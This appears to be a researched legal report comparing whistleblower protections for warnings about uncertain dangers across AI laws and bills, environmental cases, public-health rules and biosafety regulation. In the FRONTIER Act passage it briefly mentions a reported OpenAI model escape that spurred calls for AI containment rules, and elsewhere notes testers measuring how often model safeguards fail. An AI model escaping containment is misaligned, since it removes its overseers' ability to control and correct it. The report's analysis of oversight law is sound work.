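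The bill defines an AI violation as either a violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting people who disclose such a danger. The text is slightly narrower, because the violation is the company's failure to respond to the danger. If a tester found a dangerous capability in the morning and told a regulator that afternoon, before managers had time to respond, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to do anything. The tester would be in a stronger position after warning a manager and receiving no adequate answer, though the bill doesn't formally require an internal report first.

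The bill protects information about conduct that a person reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation, and the present tense may also cause trouble. The Fourth Circuit relied on the same word when it refused to protect a prediction in Livingston's case. The effect should be smaller here, because a company can fail to respond today to a harm that may come years later. Congress could still avoid the argument by covering failures that are "about to occur" and by protecting disclosures of the danger itself.

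The bill sets a much lower threshold for security warnings. It defines an AI security vulnerability as any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An employee would not have to show that theft was likely or would hurt anybody. A remote possibility would therefore be enough for a warning that someone might steal a model, but a warning that the same model might help to kill people would have to involve a substantial and specific danger. This difference is hard to defend. Legislators may have thought security lapses easier to verify, since an investigator can inspect a lock or a password system, but a failed safeguard is often just as easy to test.

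The bill's remedies are stronger than those in Illinois's AI law. Employees would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive their rights or require them to go to arbitration first. The bill also expressly covers disclosures to members of Congress, which SB 53 may or may not cover.

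In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it has to pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues say it follows good practice "to an extent" and consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

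The FRONTIER Act could affect whistleblowers differently. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to consider the bill in September and to add rules on containing AI models, after the OpenAI escape. If federal law required companies to contain models during tests, an employee who found a weak test environment could report a violation. In California, section 1102.5 would protect that report without any new whistleblower provision.

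By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. If Congress did so without creating duties of its own, employees in California and New York could lose the ability to report the violations now covered by SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Grassley's bill would not fill that gap, because its list of violations includes breaches of federal law but not state law.

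The table compares the laws with Grassley's bill. The dangers in it need not involve any breach of law unless the entry mentions one.

| Law or bill | Subject of the report | Certainty required | Persons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: danger | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind) | Reasonable cause to believe | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
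| California, SB 53: internal channel | The same danger, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Good faith to use the channel; reasonable cause for a retaliation claim | The same employees, at large developers only |
| California, section 1102.5 | Breach of any law, including SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe | All employees |
| New York, general whistleblower law (the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section) | Breach of law, or substantial and specific danger to the public | Reasonable belief | Employees, former employees and many contractors |
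| Illinois, AI law (from January 2027) | Same danger threshold as SB 53, or a breach of the AI law | Reasonable cause to believe | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Breach of law, or substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Good faith | All employees |
| EU, AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Breach of the AI Act that has occurred or is very likely | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Workers whose contracts come under EU law |
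| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted; the 2026 defense-bill amendment is nearly identical) | Breach of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI | Reasonable belief | Current and former employees and contractors |

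## Whether law can judge harm that has not happened: environmental law

Courts applying any of these danger thresholds must assess harm that has not happened, and critics say they can only guess. American judges have made such assessments in pollution cases for half a century, because a regulator who waits until people are visibly ill may be too late to help them. Two federal appeals courts worked out the basic method in the mid-1970s.

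### Asbestos in the drinking water

From 1955, the Reserve Mining Company crushed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the waste into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. The federal government sued in 1972, and three states and several environmental groups joined the suit. In June 1973 the plaintiffs began to argue that the waste contained fibers almost identical to asbestos. Doctors knew that workers who inhaled asbestos had higher rates of cancer, but it was unclear whether swallowing the fibers had the same effect.

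The trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days, appointed independent experts, and in April 1974 ordered the company to stop at once. The order would have closed a plant that produced 12% of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *compromise on taconite*. The appeals court suspended the order two days later, and in June extended the suspension because it saw no "demonstrable hazard". Environmental Law Reporter's *Eighth Circuit Lifts Ban on Reserve's Asbestos Dumping in Lake Superior* (1974) pointed out that cancer often takes ten to twenty years to appear. The plant had been running for 19 years, so the good health of people in Duluth was weak evidence that the dumping was safe.

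In March 1975 the Eighth Circuit decided the whole case, *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, and ruled against the company. The court accepted that nobody had shown any harm to public health and that the danger was not imminent. But the water-pollution statute covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the court read this to include potential harm. It was enough that the waste might cause cancer under "an acceptable but unproved medical theory".

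The court then matched the remedy to the strength of the evidence. It gave Reserve a reasonable time to start dumping on land or close the plant. It also told the company to reduce its air emissions promptly, because the evidence of danger from breathing the fibers was stronger. Reserve proposed to spend about $243 million on the change.

Later studies did not confirm that the water was a serious threat, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Critics can fairly call $243 million a high price for addressing a danger that may not have existed, although the money would also have paid for cleaner air. The court had asked whether the concern was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, so reassuring evidence found later does not make its answer wrong. A reasonable-belief test applies the same standard to a whistleblower.

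### Weighing probability against severity

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American motor gasoline contained it. Lead is poisonous in high concentrations, but people also absorbed it from food and old paint, and nobody could tell which lead in a child's blood had come from cars. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of gasoline to half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed this if emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

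The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town it never reaches. He also refused to set a minimum probability for danger, because danger has "reciprocal elements" of probability and severity. Either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a smaller one may endanger the public.

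Wright added that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means that the expected harm must reach a fixed level. If a 50% chance of ten deaths were just enough, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths would be enough too, since both equal five expected deaths. The court reasoned by comparison with the Minnesota case, observing that the risk of lead poisoning was more certain than the risk of cancer there and that the EPA's remedy was also gradual. It did not calculate expected harm and had no figures for doing so.

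This approach would settle a question that the Federal Circuit left open in the police chief's case, whether a very large harm can make up for a low probability. It does not bind courts in whistleblower cases, which interpret different statutes. The two pollution rulings also support each other less than they seem to. Wright had dissented when a smaller panel of judges first struck down the lead rules. The Eighth Circuit relied on that dissent, and a year later Wright's majority opinion relied on the Eighth Circuit. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the EPA's judgment with "great deference" and needed only to find a rational basis for it. In Minnesota, judges weighed the medical evidence themselves, so that case is better evidence that courts can judge such risks themselves.

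The lead decision contains another idea useful for whistleblower law, that Congress can require more proof where a finding has greater consequences. A different section of the Clean Air Act let the EPA list a pollutant for national control only if it had an actual "adverse effect" on health. The D.C. Circuit thought this stricter test reasonable because listing a pollutant led to national standards and compulsory state plans, which took priority over cost.

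By the same reasoning, a law should require less evidence to protect a person who reports a danger than to act on the report. A judge can protect an employee without deciding whether the danger is real enough to justify closing a plant.

### Waste that "may present" a danger

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main federal law on waste, uses still more cautious wording. It lets the government, and since 1984 private citizens, sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". In the Minnesota case, the Eighth Circuit had said that "imminent and substantial endangerment" implies a greater risk than "endangering" alone. But the words "may present" make the test easier to meet, because the plaintiff has to prove only that the endangerment may exist.

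"Imminent" still sets a limit, which the Supreme Court explained in *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). KFC Western had paid $211,000 to remove oil-contaminated soil from a restaurant site in Los Angeles, and later sued the previous owners to recover the money. It lost because the soil no longer threatened anyone. The Court said the threat must be present now, although its impact may come later. The Federal Circuit's rule against warnings of merely future dangers may rest on a similar distinction.

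Ten years later, a federal appeals court in Boston applied the statute to a chemical plant that had released mercury into the Penobscot River in Maine. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), it held that the plaintiffs needed to show only a reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat. It upheld an order that the company pay for a scientific study of the river. The court could order the study without first deciding how much damage the mercury would do, because that uncertainty was a reason to investigate.

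### The demand for a significant risk

The Supreme Court was less willing to act on uncertain evidence in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had evidence of leukemia at much higher exposures, but only indications that 10 parts per million might cause some cases. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry.

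The Supreme Court set the new limit aside. The statute authorized standards that provide "safe" workplaces, and the leading opinion, which four justices joined in its main parts, held that safe does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA had to find a significant risk to workers before regulating. Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapors significant.

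One in a thousand is far below "probable", so the decision did not adopt the manufacturers' argument from the lead case. It was stricter in requiring OSHA to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, although the agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An agency could therefore regulate a small risk if it was fairly confident that the risk was real. The theory that swallowed fibers cause cancer might have failed this test because it was unproved.

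OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after producing numerical estimates of the leukemia risk. So the Court's demand could be met, at least for a chemical whose effects on workers scientists had studied for decades. But for seven years the law allowed employers to expose workers to ten times the new limit.

The benzene decision is the best authority for doubting that courts should protect uncertain warnings, but it concerned a rule that would have imposed large costs on whole industries. The justices did not say that a worker who suspected a danger at 10 parts per million had to prove it before speaking.

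### A duty to report early evidence

Chemical companies must often report a danger before anyone could prove it. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to any business that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the business obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, it must tell the EPA immediately, unless it knows the agency already has adequate information. The EPA asks companies to report within 30 calendar days.

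The EPA's *Reporting Requirements* page explains that the information "need not be complete or definitive". Preliminary results, draft reports and small studies used to choose doses for a larger one can qualify. A company does not have to search for evidence of risk, but the EPA treats it as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know, so deliberately avoiding the information is no defense.

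The EPA asks for less evidence of exposure when the possible harm is worse. For some effects on human health, it accepts a chemical's presence on the market as sufficient evidence that people are exposed. Its *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) lists effects that companies should report, including any instance of cancer, birth defects or death in which one or a few chemicals are "strongly implicated". For contamination, the EPA looks beyond the presence of a chemical in soil or water for signs that significant exposure has occurred or is substantially likely.

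This is much the same trade-off between severity and probability as in the lead case, but a company's safety staff can apply it without calculating anything. The duty to report is binding, but the guidance is not.

The duty works only if companies comply with it. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. According to the agency, the company had evidence in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and later found the chemical in public drinking water near its West Virginia plant. DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained administratively under a federal environmental law, but it had received the 1981 information about 20 years late.

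An employee who had told the EPA in 1981 would have needed only to reasonably believe that DuPont was breaking section 8(e) by withholding the result, without having to show that PFOA had hurt anyone or probably would. A duty to report early evidence therefore lowers the threshold for whistleblowers as well as companies, because an employee can report a company's failure to disclose that evidence.

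### Employees who warn about pollution

Employees have less protection when they cannot point to a failure of that kind. OSHA, part of the Department of Labor, enforces the whistleblower provisions of six federal laws on air, water, drinking water, waste, toxic chemicals and the cleanup of contaminated sites. These provisions protect people who take part in enforcing the laws, and the Department has long applied them to employees who complain only to their managers.

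The leading court decision on such internal complaints concerns Joseph Guttman, who ran a New Jersey sewage authority's laboratory. The Clean Water Act required the authority to charge customers their fair share of its costs, and the authority relied on industrial customers to sample their own waste. From 1981 Guttman complained repeatedly that this system was unreliable and illegal. The authority's lawyer rejected each of his arguments, and the authority eliminated his job in 1984.

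An administrative law judge ruled against Guttman in 1985. The Secretary of Labor reversed the ruling in 1992, finding it irrelevant whether Guttman was "profoundly misguided". The Third Circuit agreed in *Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners v. United States Department of Labor* (1993) that the law protects all good-faith internal complaints. It reasoned that employees would keep quiet if the law protected only complaints that survived later scrutiny, and that an employer can explain its policy to someone who has misunderstood it.

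The Third Circuit deferred to the Secretary's reading of the statute. Judges no longer defer in this way, but the result might well survive, because the court also thought that the statute's purpose and history supported that reading, and most other appeals courts had read similar laws the same way.

In *Minard v. Nerco Delamar Co.*, the Secretary extended the principle to mistakes of law. Minard had wrongly believed that antifreeze and used oil were regulated as hazardous waste. According to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the Secretary found this belief reasonable in light of Minard's training and the complicated history of the rules on used oil. A Department of Labor decision describes another case, in which a judge doubted that argon gas leaks could harm the environment at all but still found that the employee reasonably believed the leaks were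 illegal.

Guttman and Minard complained about things their employers were already doing. A person who predicts harm must meet a further condition. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Whistleblower Protection Provisions of Six Environmental Statutes* (2021) accepts a reasonable belief that misconduct "is likely to occur", but not a complaint that rests on "numerous assumptions and speculation". The complaint must also be specific enough for the employer or an agency to investigate.

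Environmental law protects some warnings about harm that has not happened. An employee named Timmons objected to a plan to bury four oil barrels that he believed were leaking, and his employer sent the barrels to a disposal company instead. The employer argued that it had never carried out the plan, but the Administrative Review Board ruled in 1998 that this did not matter. This is fairer than the British approach, under which an employer may defeat a claim by showing that it would have fixed the problem.

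OSHA gives the example of a janitor who sees paint and cleaning supplies in rusty containers in a shed near a boat launch, in an area that occasionally floods. The janitor's complaint may be protected although no flood is coming and nothing has leaked. Anyone can see the rust and the water, and the area has flooded before.

Patrick Crosby, who worked for Hughes Aircraft, had no such evidence. He feared that a planned computer program would contain a bug that could affect a gas detector. In 1993 the Secretary ruled that his complaint was not protected because it depended on too many speculative assumptions. Nobody had begun to write the program, and Crosby had not based his fear on an existing program or its use in a particular device. The Secretary contrasted him with Guttman and with an engineer who had tested instruments already installed in a nuclear plant.

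Courts have not tested this reasoning in Crosby's case. The Ninth Circuit's *Patrick Crosby v. United States Department of Labor Hughes Aircraft Company* (1995) upheld his dismissal for poor work, insubordination and refusing to work on the project. The managers who fired him had not understood that he was raising an environmental problem. The decision is not precedent, and it left open whether his complaint was protected.

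The Board reached similar conclusions in two later cases. In 2006 it ruled against Saporito, who had complained that gas might have collected in three manholes his crew had opened, ignited, and polluted the air and water. The Board accepted for the sake of argument that manholes can hold explosive gas, but saw no evidence that pollution would follow. In 2007 it ruled against McKoy, who had warned a Senate aide and a security official about lax security at the federal Plum Island Animal Disease Center. McKoy testified that he "could have" stolen dangerous material, but offered no supporting evidence, and the center had elaborate measures to prevent theft.

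McKoy's case is the closest of these to a warning about misuse, and it shows the kind of evidence such an employee needs. His claim would have been much stronger if he had carried a harmless test sample past the guards. But the Department of Labor's account of the case mentions only the weakness of his evidence, not how much damage a stolen pathogen could do. Under the reasoning of the lead case, the severity of that harm would have lowered the probability he had to show.

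The Board gave more weight to severity in its 2002 ruling on nuclear weapons workers. It refused to make them prove that a nuclear incident would otherwise have happened, because that requirement would defeat the purpose of reducing the risk of an accident.

A claim can also fail because of the subject of the warning. A worker who is worried only about asbestos inside a building has no protection under the Clean Air Act, which covers outside air. Employees must also file most environmental claims within 30 days. According to statutory texts collected by the nonprofit PEER (2014), a law on asbestos in schools allows 90 days and protects anyone who gives information about a "potential violation" to any other person. That wording would suit an early warning better than the rules in the other statutes, although the warning must still relate to a possible breach.

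### What carries over to other hazards

The pollution cases show that judges can assess a danger before it causes harm, but those judges had good evidence to work with. Toxicologists often have dose-response data, which show how a substance's effects change with the amount a person absorbs. In the lead case, the court had evidence that people normally had 10 to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and that symptoms might appear at 50 to 60. Even the unproved theory about Lake Superior was based on known cancers among workers who had inhaled asbestos.

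A tester of a new AI model has only part of this. The tester can measure how often the safeguards fail and how the failure rate rises when users try harder to get around them, which is a little like measuring a dose. But nobody has data linking those failures to deaths, so a judge who wanted estimates like OSHA's 1987 estimates for benzene would probably never get them.

The reporting duty in section 8(e) does not depend on such numbers, so it is easier to adapt. A legislature could require AI developers to tell a government office within 30 days about test results that reasonably support the conclusion that a model presents a serious risk. This duty would give an employee a violation to report, as SB 53's ban on false statements does, but it would apply to a single alarming result before the company had published anything.

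It would be difficult to decide which results count. The EPA could write its list of reportable effects because doctors already knew what cancer and birth defects were and had experience tracing them to chemicals. Officials writing a similar list for AI would have much less experience.

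## Whether a warning must wait for proof: public health and biosafety law

Public-health officials have the same difficulty with new diseases, which nobody can list in advance. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on outbreaks, address this with a few questions that a government can answer before anyone has identified the disease.

### Notifying what "may" be an emergency

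The questions are in Annex 2 of the Regulations. A government must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, including those of unknown cause, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries or that other countries will restrict travel or trade. These last two risks are separate questions, and the government must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the four is yes.

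A cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia cases could meet this test on the first two questions alone, even if officials did not know the cause or whether the disease spreads from person to person.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) gives a government 24 hours to notify the WHO of all events that "may constitute" an international emergency. As in the American waste statute, the word "may" lowers the burden considerably. But the 24 hours begin only after officials have assessed the event. The Regulations expect countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, yet a government reluctant to notify can delay by prolonging its assessment.

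The amendments, which the WHO's member states adopted in June 2024, deal with part of this problem. A government that has too little information to answer the questions "should" now keep the WHO advised, where the old text said "may". The WHO "should" tell other countries about a sufficiently serious risk when the government concerned refuses its help. Neither provision uses "shall". The amendments became binding on September 19, 2025, according to the South Centre (2025), except on countries that rejected them, including the United States.

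Governments can accept such a low threshold partly because notifying the WHO commits them to little. The WHO uses the information to verify the event and offer help, and generally does not pass it to other countries until it declares an emergency or another listed condition applies. Advocates of a credible-risk standard for AI propose a similar arrangement, in which weak evidence would go to an official who can keep it confidential and check it.

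The Regulations do much less for a doctor who gives a warning before the government does. The WHO may consider reports from other sources, but it must normally try to verify them with the government concerned, and it may keep the source's identity confidential only where this is "duly justified". No article prohibits a government or hospital from punishing the doctor for the warning.

### Li Wenliang

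In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, China, began admitting patients with unexplained pneumonia. On December 27, Zhang Jixian, the head of a respiratory department, told her hospital about three of them, and the hospital told the district's disease-control center, according to Xinhua (2020), China's state news agency. The city began investigating the same day. On December 30, its health commission ordered hospitals to report such cases, and somebody posted the order online within 12 minutes.

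That afternoon Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, wrote to a chat group of his medical-school classmates that seven people from a seafood market had confirmed SARS. According to Xinhua's interview with the official investigators, he attached a laboratory result marked positive for SARS coronavirus with "high confidence" and an 11-second video of a lung scan. Others shared screenshots of the messages widely.

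Hospital managers questioned Li the next morning and told him to write a statement. He said he had wanted his classmates to take precautions. On January 3 the police summoned him and had him sign a reprimand that included a threat of arrest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*. Li went back to work, fell ill a week later and died of the disease on February 7, aged 34.

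The National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency, sent investigators to Wuhan after Li's death. Their March 19 report, Xinhua's *国家监委调查组发布李文亮医生有关情况调查通报* (2020), found that the police should not have issued the reprimand and had not followed proper procedure. An officer and an auxiliary had interviewed Li, and the officer then signed the name of a colleague who was not there, according to Xinmin Evening News' *关于群众反映的涉及李文亮医生有关情况调查的通报* (2020). Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reported that the police withdrew the reprimand and apologized within hours. They also disciplined two officers.

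According to China Daily, the inquiry found that Li had not meant to disturb public order but had forwarded unverified, partly inaccurate messages. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) interpreted the announcement as a message from China's leadership that Li belonged to the Communist Party and that nobody should make him a folk hero or a symbol of opposition. The investigators criticized how the police had handled Li but did not decide whether a doctor who gives such a warning should have to answer to the police at all.

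Li's one error was to say that the patients had SARS, when they had a new virus related to it. If the law protects only warnings that prove true, the police had a case against him. Under a reasonable-belief test they would have had almost none, because a laboratory result marked positive for SARS gives a doctor good grounds for thinking that a patient has it. The mistake did not affect his advice, since the same precautions would have helped against either virus.

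Zhang reported through the official channels three days before Li and set off an investigation, which could be cited in favor of those channels. But they did not work as China had designed them. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, the government built an online system so that clinicians could report directly to the national disease-control center. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, found that the center's director instead learned of the outbreak from social media on December 30. According to Yang, the authorities had plenty of information, including several genetic sequences of the virus, but officials tried to manage the outbreak locally and did not alert the public in time.

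### China's 2025 laws

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress revised the country's Infectious Diseases Law in April 2025, and the new version took effect that September. The revised law, *中华人民共和国传染病防治法* (2025), requires medical staff to report online, within two hours, a new disease or a sudden outbreak of unknown cause, and it bars anyone from interfering with a report. A hospital that conceals or delays a report risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and in serious cases the staff responsible can lose their licenses.

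Under Article 51, a person or organization that reports an outbreak bears no legal liability if an investigation rules it out. The article doesn't require good faith or reasonable grounds, so read alone it would excuse even a malicious report. But Article 111 lets officials fine anyone who intentionally invents or spreads false information about an outbreak, up to 1,000 yuan for an individual, and the police can impose further penalties. Read together, the two articles make a false alarm punishable only if the person knew it was false.

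The exemption's text mentions only cases where investigators find no outbreak, although Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025) described it as covering people who promptly report new diseases. The text does not expressly cover someone like Li, who was right that there was an outbreak but wrong about the disease. A sensible official would also excuse that person, since it would be odd to treat a partly correct warning more harshly than a false alarm.

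Protection also depends on whom the person told. *April 2025*, a newsletter on China's legislature (Changhao, 2025), describes Article 51 as a safe harbor for those who "(lawfully)" report. The law tells members of the public to report to a nearby disease-control center or hospital, or to the government's disease-control department. Li told a chat group of former classmates, which is none of these. He could argue today that he did not intentionally spread anything false, which should protect him from the fine, but he probably could not rely on the exemption for reports.

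Article 51 also does not expressly stop an employer from demoting a doctor who raises a false alarm. The ban on interference might prohibit this, if officials treat punishment after one report as interference with the next. The law is more explicit about people who report violations. Article 98 requires officials to keep their identities confidential and protect their lawful rights. A nurse who reports that a hospital broke the disinfection rules therefore has clearer legal protection than one who reports an unexplained illness.

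A second statute covers some warnings given before anyone is ill. Under the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025), the Public Health Emergency Response Law, everyone must immediately report an emergency that has occurred or "may occur". Emergencies include mass poisonings as well as epidemics, so a worker who found a toxic chemical leaking toward a reservoir would have to report it. The law, in force since November 1, 2025, also excuses people who report if investigators find that there was no emergency.

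In February 2026, the Chinese government added rewards for the first people to report major outbreaks. Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled Covid-19, but doubts that laws can remove officials' reasons for hiding problems. Yang warns that bad news "may remain costly to transmit". A doctor protected by law may still fear losing a promotion.

### The health-privacy exception

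American law sets an unusually low threshold for health workers to show officials confidential records. The federal privacy rule normally forbids hospitals and their staff to disclose patient information without permission. Under an exception, 45 CFR 164.502(j), a hospital does not break the rule if an employee discloses records to officials in the good-faith belief that the hospital's care, services or conditions potentially endanger "one or more patients, workers, or the public". A good-faith belief that the hospital has broken the law or professional standards also qualifies, but is not required.

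Suppose a nurse suspects that a new way of cleaning surgical instruments leaves bacteria on them. Two patients have had infections, which may be a coincidence. Because of the word "potentially," the nurse can send their records to the state health department without proving that the instruments caused the infections, or even that they probably did.

The rule makes up for this by limiting who may receive the records. The nurse may give them to a public-health authority or oversight agency with power to investigate, an accreditation body, or a lawyer the nurse has consulted about the legal options, but not to a journalist.

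However, the exception mainly protects the hospital. The hospital has not violated the privacy rule, and a related provision frees it from its usual duty to discipline staff who disclose records improperly. Neither provision forbids the hospital to fire the nurse. For that protection, the nurse would need another law, such as California's statute on health facilities, which protects complaints about unsafe patient care and presumes retaliation if the facility acts against the worker within 120 days of the complaint. In a state without such a law, a worker could be fired for a lawful disclosure.

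### Rick Bright

Rick Bright directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the federal agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. In a May 2020 complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, he alleged that from January he had pressed his superiors in the Department of Health and Human Services to secure masks and other supplies against the new coronavirus. He had also resisted making chloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump was promoting, widely available to Covid-19 patients without good evidence that it worked. In April the department moved him to a narrower job at the National Institutes of Health.

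The department disputed his account. According to his lawyers, the Office of Special Counsel found reasonable grounds to believe that the transfer was retaliation, and asked the department to return him to his post for 45 days while the office investigated. The department did not reinstate him. Bright resigned in October 2020, saying that the NIH had given him no meaningful work, and settled his complaint in August 2021 for back pay and compensation.

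Bright's January warnings were predictions, because the United States then had only a handful of known cases and hospitals still had masks. The shortage could happen without anyone breaking a law, so he would have needed to show a substantial and specific danger. He had a good argument, since a shortage of one product is specific and a manufacturer's warnings supported him. But he had also given a reporter internal emails about chloroquine, and a judge might have decided the case on that disclosure alone. The case settled, so no court ruled on either disclosure. The settlement has little value as a precedent, although it shows that an agency may prefer paying to arguing in public that a correct warning was unprotected.

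Bright was a senior official with expert lawyers and the attention of Congress, and he still spent more than a year without his old job. His case is discouraging for a junior employee with the same evidence.

### Laboratory accidents and near misses

Biosafety rules require laboratories to report many accidents before anyone falls ill. The strictest American rules cover "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list that includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must notify federal officials immediately when it discovers a theft, a loss, or a release that exposed a worker or got past primary containment, and file a written report within seven days. It must report a missing vial even if somebody finds it later.

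The *NIH Guidelines* on genetic engineering, which apply to institutions that receive NIH money for such research, set a lower reporting threshold for more dangerous organisms. At biosafety level 2, which covers moderately hazardous organisms, laboratories must immediately report spills and accidents that result in "overt exposures". At level 3, where a pathogen may be deadly and spread through the air, they must report "overt or potential exposures". The EPA's guidance on chemical risks follows much the same principle.

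Neither set of rules clearly requires a report when something nearly went wrong, such as when a researcher notices before starting work that a safety cabinet's exhaust fan has failed, because there has been no exposure or release. British rules go further and require employers to report any incident that "could have resulted" in the escape of an agent likely to cause severe human illness. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they are the best available evidence about how a disaster might happen. However, requiring these reports gives officials many more to read and may tempt laboratories to describe every incident as trivial.

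A strict duty also does not guarantee a prompt report. In 2014, an influenza laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned that it had sent another government laboratory a sample contaminated with H5N1, a bird flu that has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it. The agency's leaders did not hear about the contamination for more than six weeks.

These duties fall mainly on institutions, so an individual who notices a problem depends on other rules. The select-agent regulations require laboratories to give staff the contact details of two inspector-general hotlines, where they can report safety or security concerns anonymously. Employees do not need to identify a violation or estimate a risk. But anonymity offers limited protection in a small team, where the laboratory may guess who called, and the regulations provide no remedy if it does.

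The same difference appears in the outbreak rules and the privacy exception. A government must tell the WHO about what "may" be an emergency, and a hospital does not break the privacy rule when an employee reveals a potential danger, but the person who speaks first usually has to meet a higher standard to keep their job. This is partly justified, because an authority can check a notification in an hour or a day, while a successful retaliation claim can force an employer to pay a great deal of money and keep someone it may have good reason to dismiss.

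The reason is weaker than it looks, because institutions learn what they must report from their employees. A laboratory cannot report a release that its technicians are afraid to mention. It makes little sense for the law to require reports at a low threshold but protect technicians only at a high one.

### An experiment that nobody has done yet

The gap is widest for someone who objects to an experiment before it starts. Suppose a technician at an American university learns that a colleague plans to alter a bird-flu virus next month in a way that might help it spread between mammals. The *NIH Guidelines* require approval from the institution's biosafety committee before many experiments of this kind, and the select-agent rules require federal approval for a few. If the colleague intends to go ahead without a required approval, the technician can report an imminent violation, though how well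 the law protects the technician for doing so depends on the statute and the court.

If the committee has approved the experiment, there may be no violation to report. The technician's best protection is then probably section 4712, the federal law for employees of contractors and grant recipients, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health. The pathogen, the procedure and the laboratory are all specific. But the university would argue that a committee of experts had considered the risk and accepted it, and that an escape followed by an epidemic is speculative.

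A technician at a private company without federal funding would have less legal protection, except in states such as New York and Illinois that protect reports of danger. Federal workplace-safety law protects complaints about hazards to workers, but an employee has only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint, and only the Department of Labor can sue. This law would help a technician who feared infection in the laboratory more than one who feared an outbreak in the town.

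Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer's laboratories in Groton, Connecticut, complained about safety there and said that a colleague's work with a genetically engineered virus at her bench had exposed her to it and made her ill. She went on leave and refused to return to conditions she thought unsafe, and Pfizer ended her employment in 2005. In *McClain v. Pfizer*, a federal jury awarded her $1.37 million in April 2010. It found that Pfizer had violated Connecticut's whistleblower statute, which protects reports of suspected violations to public bodies, and a state law that forbids employers to punish workers for exercising free speech rights.

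The jury did not decide whether the virus had made her ill, as she believed. She could therefore win on her complaints without proving that it had, which would have been difficult. But her complaints were about things that had already happened in her laboratory, so the verdict offers little guidance on warnings about an experiment still being planned.

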